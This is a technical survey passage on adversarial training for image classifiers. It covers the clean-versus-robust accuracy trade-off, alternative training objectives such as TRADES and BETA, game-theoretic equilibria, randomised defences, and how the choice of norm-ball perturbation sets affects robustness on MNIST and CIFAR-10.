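Some data sets force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose one feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, while a second feature is always 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on every clean input, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can always reverse that feature's sign, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 90% with or without the attack. At this budget, no classifier, however complex, can have perfect clean accuracy and robust accuracy above zero, because the attacker can turn an input of one class into an input of the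 other. With a budget below 0.1, the attacker can't do this, and a classifier that uses only the second feature gets 100% clean and robust accuracy.

The dispute is therefore about which case real data resemble. People can still recognise photographs after perturbations of up to 8/255, which suggests that the images still contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

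*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reviews the theory on the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class problem in which no linear classifier has both low clean error and low robust error. Nakkiran quantified this conflict for a similar problem, but attributed it to the simplicity of linear classifiers, so a richer class of functions might avoid it. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost less clean accuracy, which also suggests that greater capacity reduces the conflict.

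Morris and colleagues support this view with a theorem about classifiers of unlimited complexity. They compare the classifier that minimises the adversarial error with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. An earlier result by Morris and Murray gave only ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that expression is about 0.999, while √ε is about 0.18, so the earlier bound was almost uninformative even for a small budget.

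The theorem removes an objection in principle, but we can infer little about CIFAR-10 from it. It covers two classes whose densities cross cleanly at the boundary, and its constant for smooth boundaries grows in proportion to the number of input values, d. The version for finite data needs at least ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, that is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ examples. A conflict caused by too little data could therefore persist in practice even if unlimited data would resolve it.

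Experimental work tries to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by changing how the network trains. Wang and colleagues studied boundary samples, which they define as training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can still flip. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed the final robustness and could improve clean accuracy, whereas weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. Their method uses a reduced budget for boundary samples and adds a consistency term to the loss, and they report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than 14 recent methods. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, by Xue and colleagues, changes how the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses are combined. These gradients can point in conflicting directions, and a plain average then works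 poorly for both losses. The method projects one gradient relative to the other, and both accuracies rose for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

These gains are over other robust networks, so they show that earlier methods lost more clean accuracy than necessary. The 2023 network with synthetic data shows the same on a larger scale, as its clean accuracy is six points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network and its robust accuracy almost 27 points higher. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes a stricter comparison with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and finds that robust networks still lose substantial clean accuracy. Its robust CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%. Some robust networks match or exceed the ordinary reference network, which reaches 99.44%, but only for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget is fairly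 weak, since one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move an image up to 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm.

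## Whether attacker and defender should share one loss, and who moves first

In the min-max objective, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, and the attacker moves second. Neither feature depends on the choice of the perturbation set S. Several training methods keep S and change what one or both sides optimise, and separate work in game theory studies the order of play.

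### TRADES and MART

The conflict between clean and robust accuracy led to the best-known change to the objective. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into natural error, which occurs without any attack, and boundary error, which comes from inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary.

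Their toy problem shows how much clean error and error under attack can differ. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length ε, labeled minus and plus in turn. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so the classifier's error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers plus gets half of the inputs wrong, with or without an attack.

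Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. With p(x) for the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are equal. The factor 1/λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes instability. In the toy problem, a value close to zero gives the classifier that follows the labels, and a very large value gives the one that always outputs plus.

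For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a sum of this form bounds the error under attack from above. If a permitted change δ can carry x across the boundary, the scores at x and x+δ have opposite signs, so a suitable surrogate loss applied to their product is at least 1. The average of this loss is therefore at least the boundary error. They also proved that no bound that holds for every distribution and classifier can be tighter.

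The second term doesn't depend on the correct label. If the network gives "plus" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and an attack lowers this to 0.6, the divergence is 0.23 whichever label is correct. The first term is 0.11 if the label is plus and 2.30 if it is minus. One can therefore compute the second term on unlabelled images, but it also rewards the network for giving the same wrong answer on both images. MART, which Yisen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, treats training images that the network misclassifies differently from the rest.

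TRADES also changes the attacker's goal, which is now to move the network's prediction away from its prediction on the clean input. This is still a min-max problem with one shared objective, because the first term doesn't depend on δ. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack starts from the clean input plus a little random noise.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, raising 1/λ in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A wide network with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.61% under PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. When Robey and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 with each method and kept the best version, TRADES led by only 1.1 points under ten-step PGD and trailed by 1.0 under Auto-PGD.

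The proof of tightness covers only two classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that with many classes, labels to which the network assigns very low probability dominate the divergence, which sums over all classes.

### Cross-entropy as the attacker's goal

Robey and colleagues object to the attacker and defender sharing one loss. Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering cross-entropy. But the attacker may raise cross-entropy without causing any errors, because the bound can be high while the error is zero.

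Their example has two possible outcomes of an attack on a classifier with many labels. With ten labels, the numbers are:

| Outcome | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers A, where the network is unsure among all ten labels but still correct. With a thousand labels, the loss for an outcome like A would be close to 6.9, while B's loss would stay the same.

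The table doesn't show that a real attacker would face this choice. A second example of theirs shows it for a small linear classifier with three labels, whose scores at the input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first label is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the loss is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still answers correctly. At (0.57, −0.43), also within the budget, the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly answers with the third label. The loss there is only 0.92, so even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would miss this adversarial example.

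Both examples need at least three labels. With two, cross-entropy depends only on the difference between the two scores and increases whenever the wrong score rises relative to the correct one. The perturbation with the highest loss is therefore also the most likely to change the answer, so the objection does not apply.

### The bilevel problem and BETA

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to let the attacker maximise the margin of the error. Write f_j for the network's score for label j. An adversarial example exists exactly when some permitted change lifts a wrong label's score above that of the correct one, so the attacker can look for the largest difference directly:

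$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one as its constraint. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but at a point the attacker has chosen by a different criterion. The game is no longer zero-sum, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

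BETA, short for "best targeted attack", solves the attacker's part as follows:

1. For each wrong label j, start a separate perturbation δ_j.
2. Move each δ_j by gradient steps that raise f_j − f_y, and project it back onto S after every step.
3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the perturbation with the largest difference.

In the three-label example, both wrong labels lead to successful attacks. For a deep network, the equivalence between a positive margin and an adversarial example holds only at the true maximum, and gradient steps may stop at a lower local maximum. BETA removes the error caused by optimizing the wrong objective, but its search can still be incomplete.

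BETA does well as an attack. With 30 steps and no restarts, it reduced the accuracy of nine leading CIFAR-10 networks to within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of the lower figures from AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier, and took about a fifth of the time on average. A version of Auto-PGD that targets wrong labels came at least as close to AutoAttack on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The results therefore support targeting wrong labels more than they support BETA in particular. They also fit Croce and Hein's finding that most of Auto-PGD's improvement over PGD came from replacing cross-entropy.

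### Reflecting the loss

Mianjy and Arora raised the same objection to maximising an upper bound, but for two classes, where the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy also minimises the margin m by which the correct label leads. In their formulation, the defender minimises log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), while the attacker maximises the reflected loss −log(1 + eᵐ). Both losses rise as m falls, so the same perturbation maximises both.

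At m = 5, cross-entropy has a slope of size 0.007 and the reflected loss has one of size 0.993. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient therefore hardly moves under cross-entropy when the network is confident and correct, much as attacks stalled on defensive distillation. Mianjy and Arora's results for a normally trained network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s fit this account. Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, the network's error was 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Under FGSM, it was 23.6% with both, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, which reflection doesn't change.

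The reflected loss is also concave in the margin, which let Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD finds a nearly worst-case attack on a two-layer network. The proof requires that some permitted change to the input make the network wrong by a clear amount, since finding a change that barely flips the answer could take arbitrarily long. If the classes are separated by a margin γ and the attacker's budget is ε, the bound on the number of training updates grows roughly in proportion to 1/(γ − ε)². Compared with ε = 0, the bound is about four times larger when ε is half of γ and about a hundred times larger when ε is 90% of γ.

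With more than two labels, the attacker must choose which wrong label to favour. Mianjy and Arora chose the one with the highest score and gave an example in which this fails. The scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), and the budget is 0.3. The second label starts with the second-highest score, but its score is always half that of the first. The third starts at 0 and reaches 3 when x₂ = 0.3, while the first stays at 2. BETA would find this attack because it tries every wrong label.

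Changing only the attacker's loss made little difference to training on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255 and 16 attack steps, accuracy under PGD was 48.92% for networks trained with the ordinary attack loss and 48.79% for those trained with the reflected one. Across the budgets and step counts that Mianjy and Arora tried, the difference was at most about 0.6 percentage points.

### The shared loss as a cause of robust overfitting

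Robey and colleagues make a stronger claim about training. They argue that robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test images, comes from the shared loss, and that a correct formulation is enough to remove it. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best version of each network and the last one:

| Training method and attack steps | Clean, best | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
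|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% | 49.08% | 41.12% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37% | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11% | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA training clearly avoids most of the fall, but the cause is harder to establish because BETA changes several things at once. With ten labels, it runs nine searches per image and trains on the most successful one, while PGD training runs only one search. Isolating the effect of the loss would require giving PGD training nine searches too.

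A better search can help even when the loss stays the same. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) kept cross-entropy for both sides and let the attack choose its step size by halving it until the loss rose enough. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%, and accuracy under the improved attack from 86.09% to 88.00%. They measured robustness rather than overfitting, but their result shows that we can't credit a gain from BETA to the new loss without a further test. Mianjy and Arora's CIFAR-10 experiment isolated the loss, but its networks trained for only 20 epochs, while the fall in Robey and colleagues' PGD run began after epoch 100.

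The argument also does not fully explain robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images while it declines on new ones. A badly chosen attack goal is equally bad for both sets of images, so it could explain why robustness is low everywhere, but explaining the growing difference requires some further step. A shortage of data explains that difference more directly. Robey and colleagues also cite work on memorisation, smoothing and data augmentation, which they regard as treating symptoms.

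BETA largely prevents robust overfitting, but it takes considerably more computation per epoch, and why it works is not yet known. The practical gain is also small for anyone who already keeps the best checkpoint from training instead of the last. The best checkpoints from ten-step PGD and ten-step BETA training differ by 0.04 points in accuracy under Auto-PGD.

### What a low surrogate loss guarantees under attack

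The defender's use of a surrogate loss has its own problem. Without an attacker, cross-entropy is calibrated, meaning that minimizing the expected loss also minimizes the error. For example, if "plus" is correct for an input 70% of the time, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.61, while any score that doesn't favour plus has an expected loss of at least 0.69.

This can fail under attack, where a classifier can have a nearly optimal adversarial loss and the worst possible robust accuracy. Consider a region in which every input is equally likely to be plus or minus and the attacker can move any input to any other point. The lowest possible error here is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always answering plus. Now take a classifier whose score fluctuates between −0.01 and 0.01 within the region. The attacker can always find a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the error is 100%,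 yet the worst-case cross-entropy is only 0.698. The lowest possible value is 0.693, and shrinking the fluctuations brings the loss arbitrarily close to it. A constant score of 1 has a higher loss, 0.81, but an error of only 50%.

Any convex surrogate has this difficulty, because the average of its values at a score and at the opposite score is never less than its value at zero. Robey et al. report that Bao et al. (2020) and Meunier et al. (2022) claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for adversarial error with linear models, although some non-convex ones can be. Awasthi et al. (2021) disputed this and extended the analysis beyond linear models.

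The bilevel formulation has the same problem. With two labels, one perturbation maximizes both the attacker's margin and the cross-entropy, so the bilevel problem is identical to the ordinary min-max problem and the example applies unchanged. The example is extreme, since real photographs seldom have evenly split labels, and the earlier bound of ρ(θ)/0.69 on the error still holds. Calibration concerns cases where the lowest attainable loss is not close to zero, as on CIFAR-10.

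### Saddle points and the order of play

Mądry and colleagues called their objective a saddle-point problem. Strictly, a saddle point of a function g(θ, δ) is a pair (θ\*, δ\*) such that, for every permitted θ and δ,

$$g(\theta^*,\delta)\ \le\ g(\theta^*,\delta^*)\ \le\ g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. In game theory this is a pure Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where "pure" means that neither side randomises. If a saddle point exists, it makes no difference who moves first. In general, moving second is an advantage:

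$$\max_\delta \min_\theta g(\theta,\delta)\ \le\ \min_\theta \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$$

The min-max and max-min values can differ even in one dimension. Let g = (θ − δ)² be the loss, where the defender chooses θ and the attacker chooses δ, both between −1 and 1. If the defender moves first, the attacker picks whichever endpoint is farther from θ, and the loss is (1 + |θ|)². The defender's best choice is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender sets θ = δ and the loss is 0. The min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is 0, so there is no saddle point.

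The usual theorems guarantee a saddle point when g is convex in θ and concave in δ. This example is convex in both, and the loss of a deep network is generally neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. In adversarial training, "saddle-point problem" is therefore best read as a synonym for "min-max problem", without implying that a saddle point exists. The security guarantee holds without one because ρ(θ) already assumes that the attacker moves second. The max-min value would understate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker must choose every perturbation before the defender trains.

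### When alternating play fails to settle

Without a saddle point, a procedure in which each side repeatedly makes its best reply can cycle forever. In the example, if δ is 1, the defender sets θ to 1, the attacker switches δ to −1, and the defender then sets θ to −1. The loss alternates between 4 and 0, and θ never returns to its best value of 0. If the defender instead takes small gradient steps towards δ, the attacker switches sides each time θ crosses zero, and θ stays close to 0.

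In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022), Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved that such cycling can occur even when a saddle point exists. They studied linear classifiers on data whose features are independent given the label. Feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, which lets the attacker cancel or reverse its mean.

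Suppose a feature averages 0.01 for the plus class and the attacker's budget is 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02, and the average for the plus class becomes −0.01. A defender who retrains fully on the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02 to the original value, the average becomes 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that a non-zero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. With enough such features and enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the classifier as a whole doesn't converge.

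At equilibrium, the attacker uses a milder attack, shifting each non-robust feature by exactly its average, 0.01 in this case, so that on average the feature carries no information about the label. The defender's best reply is to give the feature no weight, and the attacker then gains nothing from a larger shift. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

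They tested the theory with 2,000 non-robust features like this one and a robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. For any linear model, the worst case has an exact formula, and substituting it into the loss and minimising the result gave 70% clean and robust accuracy.

This failure depends on how far the defender moves between attacks. In a test on handwritten 0s and 1s, the two procedures had similar robust accuracy when the defender took one gradient step per round. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20. This suggests that training for long on stored adversarial examples reduces robustness. Standard PGD training takes only one step per attack, so the test doesn't show that the usual loop fails to converge.

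### Randomised classifiers

Randomisation can restore an equilibrium where no pure one exists. In the (θ − δ)² example, if the attacker sets δ to 1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, the expected loss is θ² + 1. The attacker can therefore guarantee at least 1 even when moving first. The defender can limit the loss to 1 by choosing θ = 0, so the value is 1 whoever moves first. Only the attacker has to randomise here, because the loss is convex in θ.

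The defender can benefit from randomising when the loss counts errors. Suppose only two classifiers are available, and each has one permitted change that fools it but not the other. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker succeeds every time. If the defender tosses a coin for each input, any change succeeds at most half the time, provided the attacker commits to it before the toss. The attacker may know the odds. Randomising doesn't help against an attacker who sees the result of the toss, because the expected loss is then an average of ρ(θ) over the classifiers, which can't be lower than the smallest ρ(θ).

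Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their version of the game has no pure equilibrium and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. They take a classifier, find the best attack on it, train a second classifier as the best reply to that attack, and pick one of the two at random for each input. Attacks on either classifier can still succeed against the mixture, but no single attack works equally well on both.

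Balcan and colleagues explain why their game has a pure equilibrium and the game studied by Pinot and colleagues doesn't. Pinot and colleagues assume an attacker who leaves an input alone if changing it would not change the classifier's answer. In Balcan and colleagues' equilibrium, the attacker keeps shifting features that the classifier ignores. If the attacker stopped, those features would become useful again and the defender would go back to using them.

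Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*: the min-max and max-min values are equal if both sides may randomise. There is always an approximate equilibrium, and an exact one if some randomised classifier attains the lowest possible risk. So an attacker who knows the probabilities with which the defender picks each classifier has no advantage over one who knows nothing about the classifier and plays the best fixed strategy.

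Randomising doesn't always help the defender, even when the two values are equal. Let u(x) be the probability that a randomised two-class classifier predicts plus at x. Suppose we draw a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and define a deterministic classifier that predicts plus wherever u(x) is above t. For an input labelled minus, the attacker can raise the randomised classifier's error probability to the largest u in the permitted region. This is also the share of thresholds for which the deterministic classifier predicts plus somewhere in the region. The same holds for inputs labelled plus. Averaged over t, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same error under attack as the randomised one, so at least one of them is no worse.

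With two labels and no limit on the classifier, a deterministic defence is therefore enough against an attacker who cares only about errors. In the coin-toss example, a classifier that is right wherever either of the two classifiers is right would withstand both changes. Randomising helped only because that classifier was not available. It may help networks of limited size for the same reason. The argument does not cover Pinot and colleagues' attacker, who avoids pointless changes.

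Bungert and Schmitt work with the same kind of function u, with values between 0 and 1. Their dual formula expresses the extra risk from attacks as a maximum over strategies that assign each input a probability distribution over the points within ε of it. The training problem is convex in u, the classifier's output, and the attacker's part is linear in these distributions, so algorithms proven to converge on true saddle-point problems may become usable. But training a neural network adjusts its parameters, and the problem is still not convex in those.

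## Choosing the permitted perturbations, and what happens outside them

A small adversarial loss guarantees robustness only to the perturbations in S. The guarantee holds for any set inside S, because the worst loss over part of a set can't exceed the worst loss over all of it. For example, a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3 also withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 0.3, since such a change can't move any pixel by more than 0.3. But the ℓ2 limits that researchers test on MNIST run from 1.5 to 4.5, and the ℓ∞ guarantee doesn't extend to those.

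### Why norm balls

Mądry and colleagues wanted the changes permitted by S to leave an image looking much the same to a person. They used the ℓ∞ ball, which earlier work had treated as a natural choice, and left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

Norm balls are also convenient, because they make PGD's steps and projections cheap. The steepest step is the one that raises the loss fastest for its size. With g for the gradient and α for the step size:

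| Norm | Steepest step | Projection onto the ball of radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | α sign(g) | clip every value to between −ε and ε |
| ℓ2 | α g/‖g‖₂ | if δ is too long, shrink it to length ε |
| ℓ1 | α on the one value with the largest gradient | reduce all absolute values by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε |

The ℓ1 step is slow because it changes only one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, spread each step over the values with the largest gradients. Using the top 1% changes about 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. When they kept this percentage constant during training, the network overfitted to the attack, so they drew it at random between 0.5% and 20% each time.

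### What a norm ball leaves out and lets in

Suppose an attacker takes an MNIST image of a vertical stroke 20 pixels high and shifts the stroke sideways by one pixel. Twenty pixels turn from white to black and twenty from black to white. A person would hardly notice, but the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of 6.3 and an ℓ1 norm of 40. Typical MNIST budgets in these norms are 0.3, 2 and 10, so the shift lies far outside all three balls.

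Networks do fail on such changes. Tramèr and Boneh tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, which cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 was 71.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks but only about 9% accurate under rotations and shifts. On MNIST, an ℓ∞-trained network was 91.4% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 0.2% accurate under rotations and shifts.

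A ball can also be too large. The objective scores every changed input against the original label, so S shouldn't contain changes that alter the right answer. In the extreme case, once ε reaches 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can already raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7, which leaves 40% of the contrast. Mądry and colleagues remarked that some of their ℓ2 adversarial examples, with a budget of 4, could also mislead people.

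Results can also depend heavily on the exact radius. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply just beyond ε = 0.3, the radius they trained with. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) compared this network with a new classifier. At 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network was more accurate, at 88% against 77%. But the median change needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the new classifier, so a radius of 0.35 would have reversed the ranking.

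### The 2017 MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained this network only against ℓ∞ attacks, but reported from tests with PGD that it also resisted ℓ2 attacks, with "quite good accuracy" even at ε = 4.5. Schott and colleagues attacked the published network with a wider range of methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a new network with the same design, as did Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

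| Tested by | ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under PGD | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | 1.5 | 88% | 35% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2 | 78.1% | 11.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 92.8% | 0.0% |

Most of the drop in the first two rows came from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. With this attack, Schott and colleagues found that the median ℓ2 change needed to fool the network was 1.4, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported more than 5. The median for an ordinary network was 1.1, so ℓ∞ training had added little ℓ2 robustness.

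Tramèr and Boneh traced the discrepancy to thresholding filters in the network's first layer, with thresholds at pixel values of 0.3 and 0.7. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across either threshold, so PGD can follow a loss that is smooth, though rather flat.

An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels fully white, or raise sixteen to 0.5, and either change switches filters on. But the filters give no gradient below their thresholds, so PGD gets almost no information about which of the several hundred background pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh found that the loss rises in steps, which an attack can find by trying large changes but not by following the gradient. This gradient masking affected the ℓ2 test much more than the ℓ∞ test.

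Li and colleagues argued instead that adversarial training makes the loss flat around each image, and their attack averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise. Tramèr and Boneh objected that small gradients wouldn't explain why PGD works so well in the ℓ∞ norm. The success of the noisy attack also fits Tramèr and Boneh's account, since noise can lift some background pixels over the threshold, where the filters do have a gradient. Li and colleagues saw no similar effect on CIFAR-10. Its pixel values are spread over the whole range, so thresholding them would destroy much more information than it does on MNIST.

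Schott and colleagues described the network as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh called that charge somewhat unfair, because the network resists the perturbations it was trained to resist. The ℓ∞ result held up, and a successful ℓ2 attack doesn't refute an ℓ∞ claim. The mistake was the additional claim about ℓ2, which relied on an attack that was weak in that norm.

### Robustness in one norm tested in others

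Maini, Wong and Kolter made a broader comparison in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. They trained networks against PGD in a single norm and tested each one in three norms, with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets were 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

| Data and training norm | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks |
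|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network did almost as well under ℓ2 attacks as the ℓ2-trained network, partly because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is small next to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker switch twelve values from one end of their range to the other, and ℓ∞ training gives little protection against that.

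Training against a weak attack can also produce a poor result. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network kept only 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, although it withstood ℓ1 PGD reasonably well. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network kept 66.2%, but with a smaller budget of about 7.8.

Adversarial training on one set of perturbations can leave a network less robust to another set than ordinary training would. Schott and colleagues let an attacker change up to 12 pixels of an MNIST image by any amount. An ordinary network kept 19% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network kept 0%. The median number of pixels needed to fool the ordinary network was nine, compared with four for the ℓ∞-trained one.

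Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 times the label. The sum of the weak features averages 200 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

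An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak feature while hardly moving the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with ε = 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. After the ℓ∞ attack, a plus input has a strong feature typical of plus and weak features typical of minus. A minus input has exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. A classifier that ignores the input and always answers plus gets 50% on each.

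They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. They also cautioned that these data are much simpler than real images, so the proofs don't show that the same choice is unavoidable for photographs.

### When the matching set does harm

Adversarial training can lower robustness even when it uses the same perturbation set as the attacker. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* studies changes that remove information about the object, such as a patch covering part of it, motion blur or poor lighting. Its linear model has one informative input value, many noisy ones, and fewer training examples than input values.

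Suppose a training set has ten examples with 1,000 values each. In each example, one informative value is 3 times the label, and the others are noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move the informative value by 1. The maximum-margin classifier gives the informative value a weight of about 3 and accidental patterns in the noise a weight of about 10. On new inputs, the attack reduces the informative value to 2, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the margin. The noise contribution has a standard deviation of 10, so the error is about 27%. Training on attacked examples shrinks the informative value to 2 in the training data, which lowers its weight to about 2. Its contribution on new inputs under the same attack then falls to 2 × 2 = 4, and the error rises to about 34%.

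The paper finds the same effect on images. With few training examples, adversarial training raised the error under attack, both for CIFAR-10 images attacked with 2-by-2 black patches and for bird photographs attacked with blur or altered lighting. With many examples, training against the patches lowered this error. A developer with little data therefore can't assume that a better description of the attacker will make the network more robust.

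### Training against several sets at once

If an attacker may choose between several kinds of change, the natural choice of S is their union. The error against the union is at least as high as the average of the errors against the separate sets, and it can be much higher. If half of the inputs are vulnerable only to rotations and the other half only to ℓ∞ noise, the average error is 50% but the union error is 100%. The union error is the one that matters for security, because the attacker can use whichever change works.

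Tramèr and Boneh tested two ways of training a classifier against several perturbation sets at once. Both run a separate attack for each set. MAX trains on the example with the highest loss, while AVG trains on the examples from all the attacks. They also point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither, so combining specialised networks is not an easy alternative.

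Maini and colleagues instead merged the attacks into one, multi steepest descent (MSD):

1. From the current perturbation, take the steepest step in each norm and project each result onto that norm's ball.
2. Compute the loss at every candidate and keep the one with the highest loss.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The attack can thus start with an ℓ∞ step and finish with an ℓ1 step if that raises the loss more. The results below use the same budgets as the single-norm table:

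| Data and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
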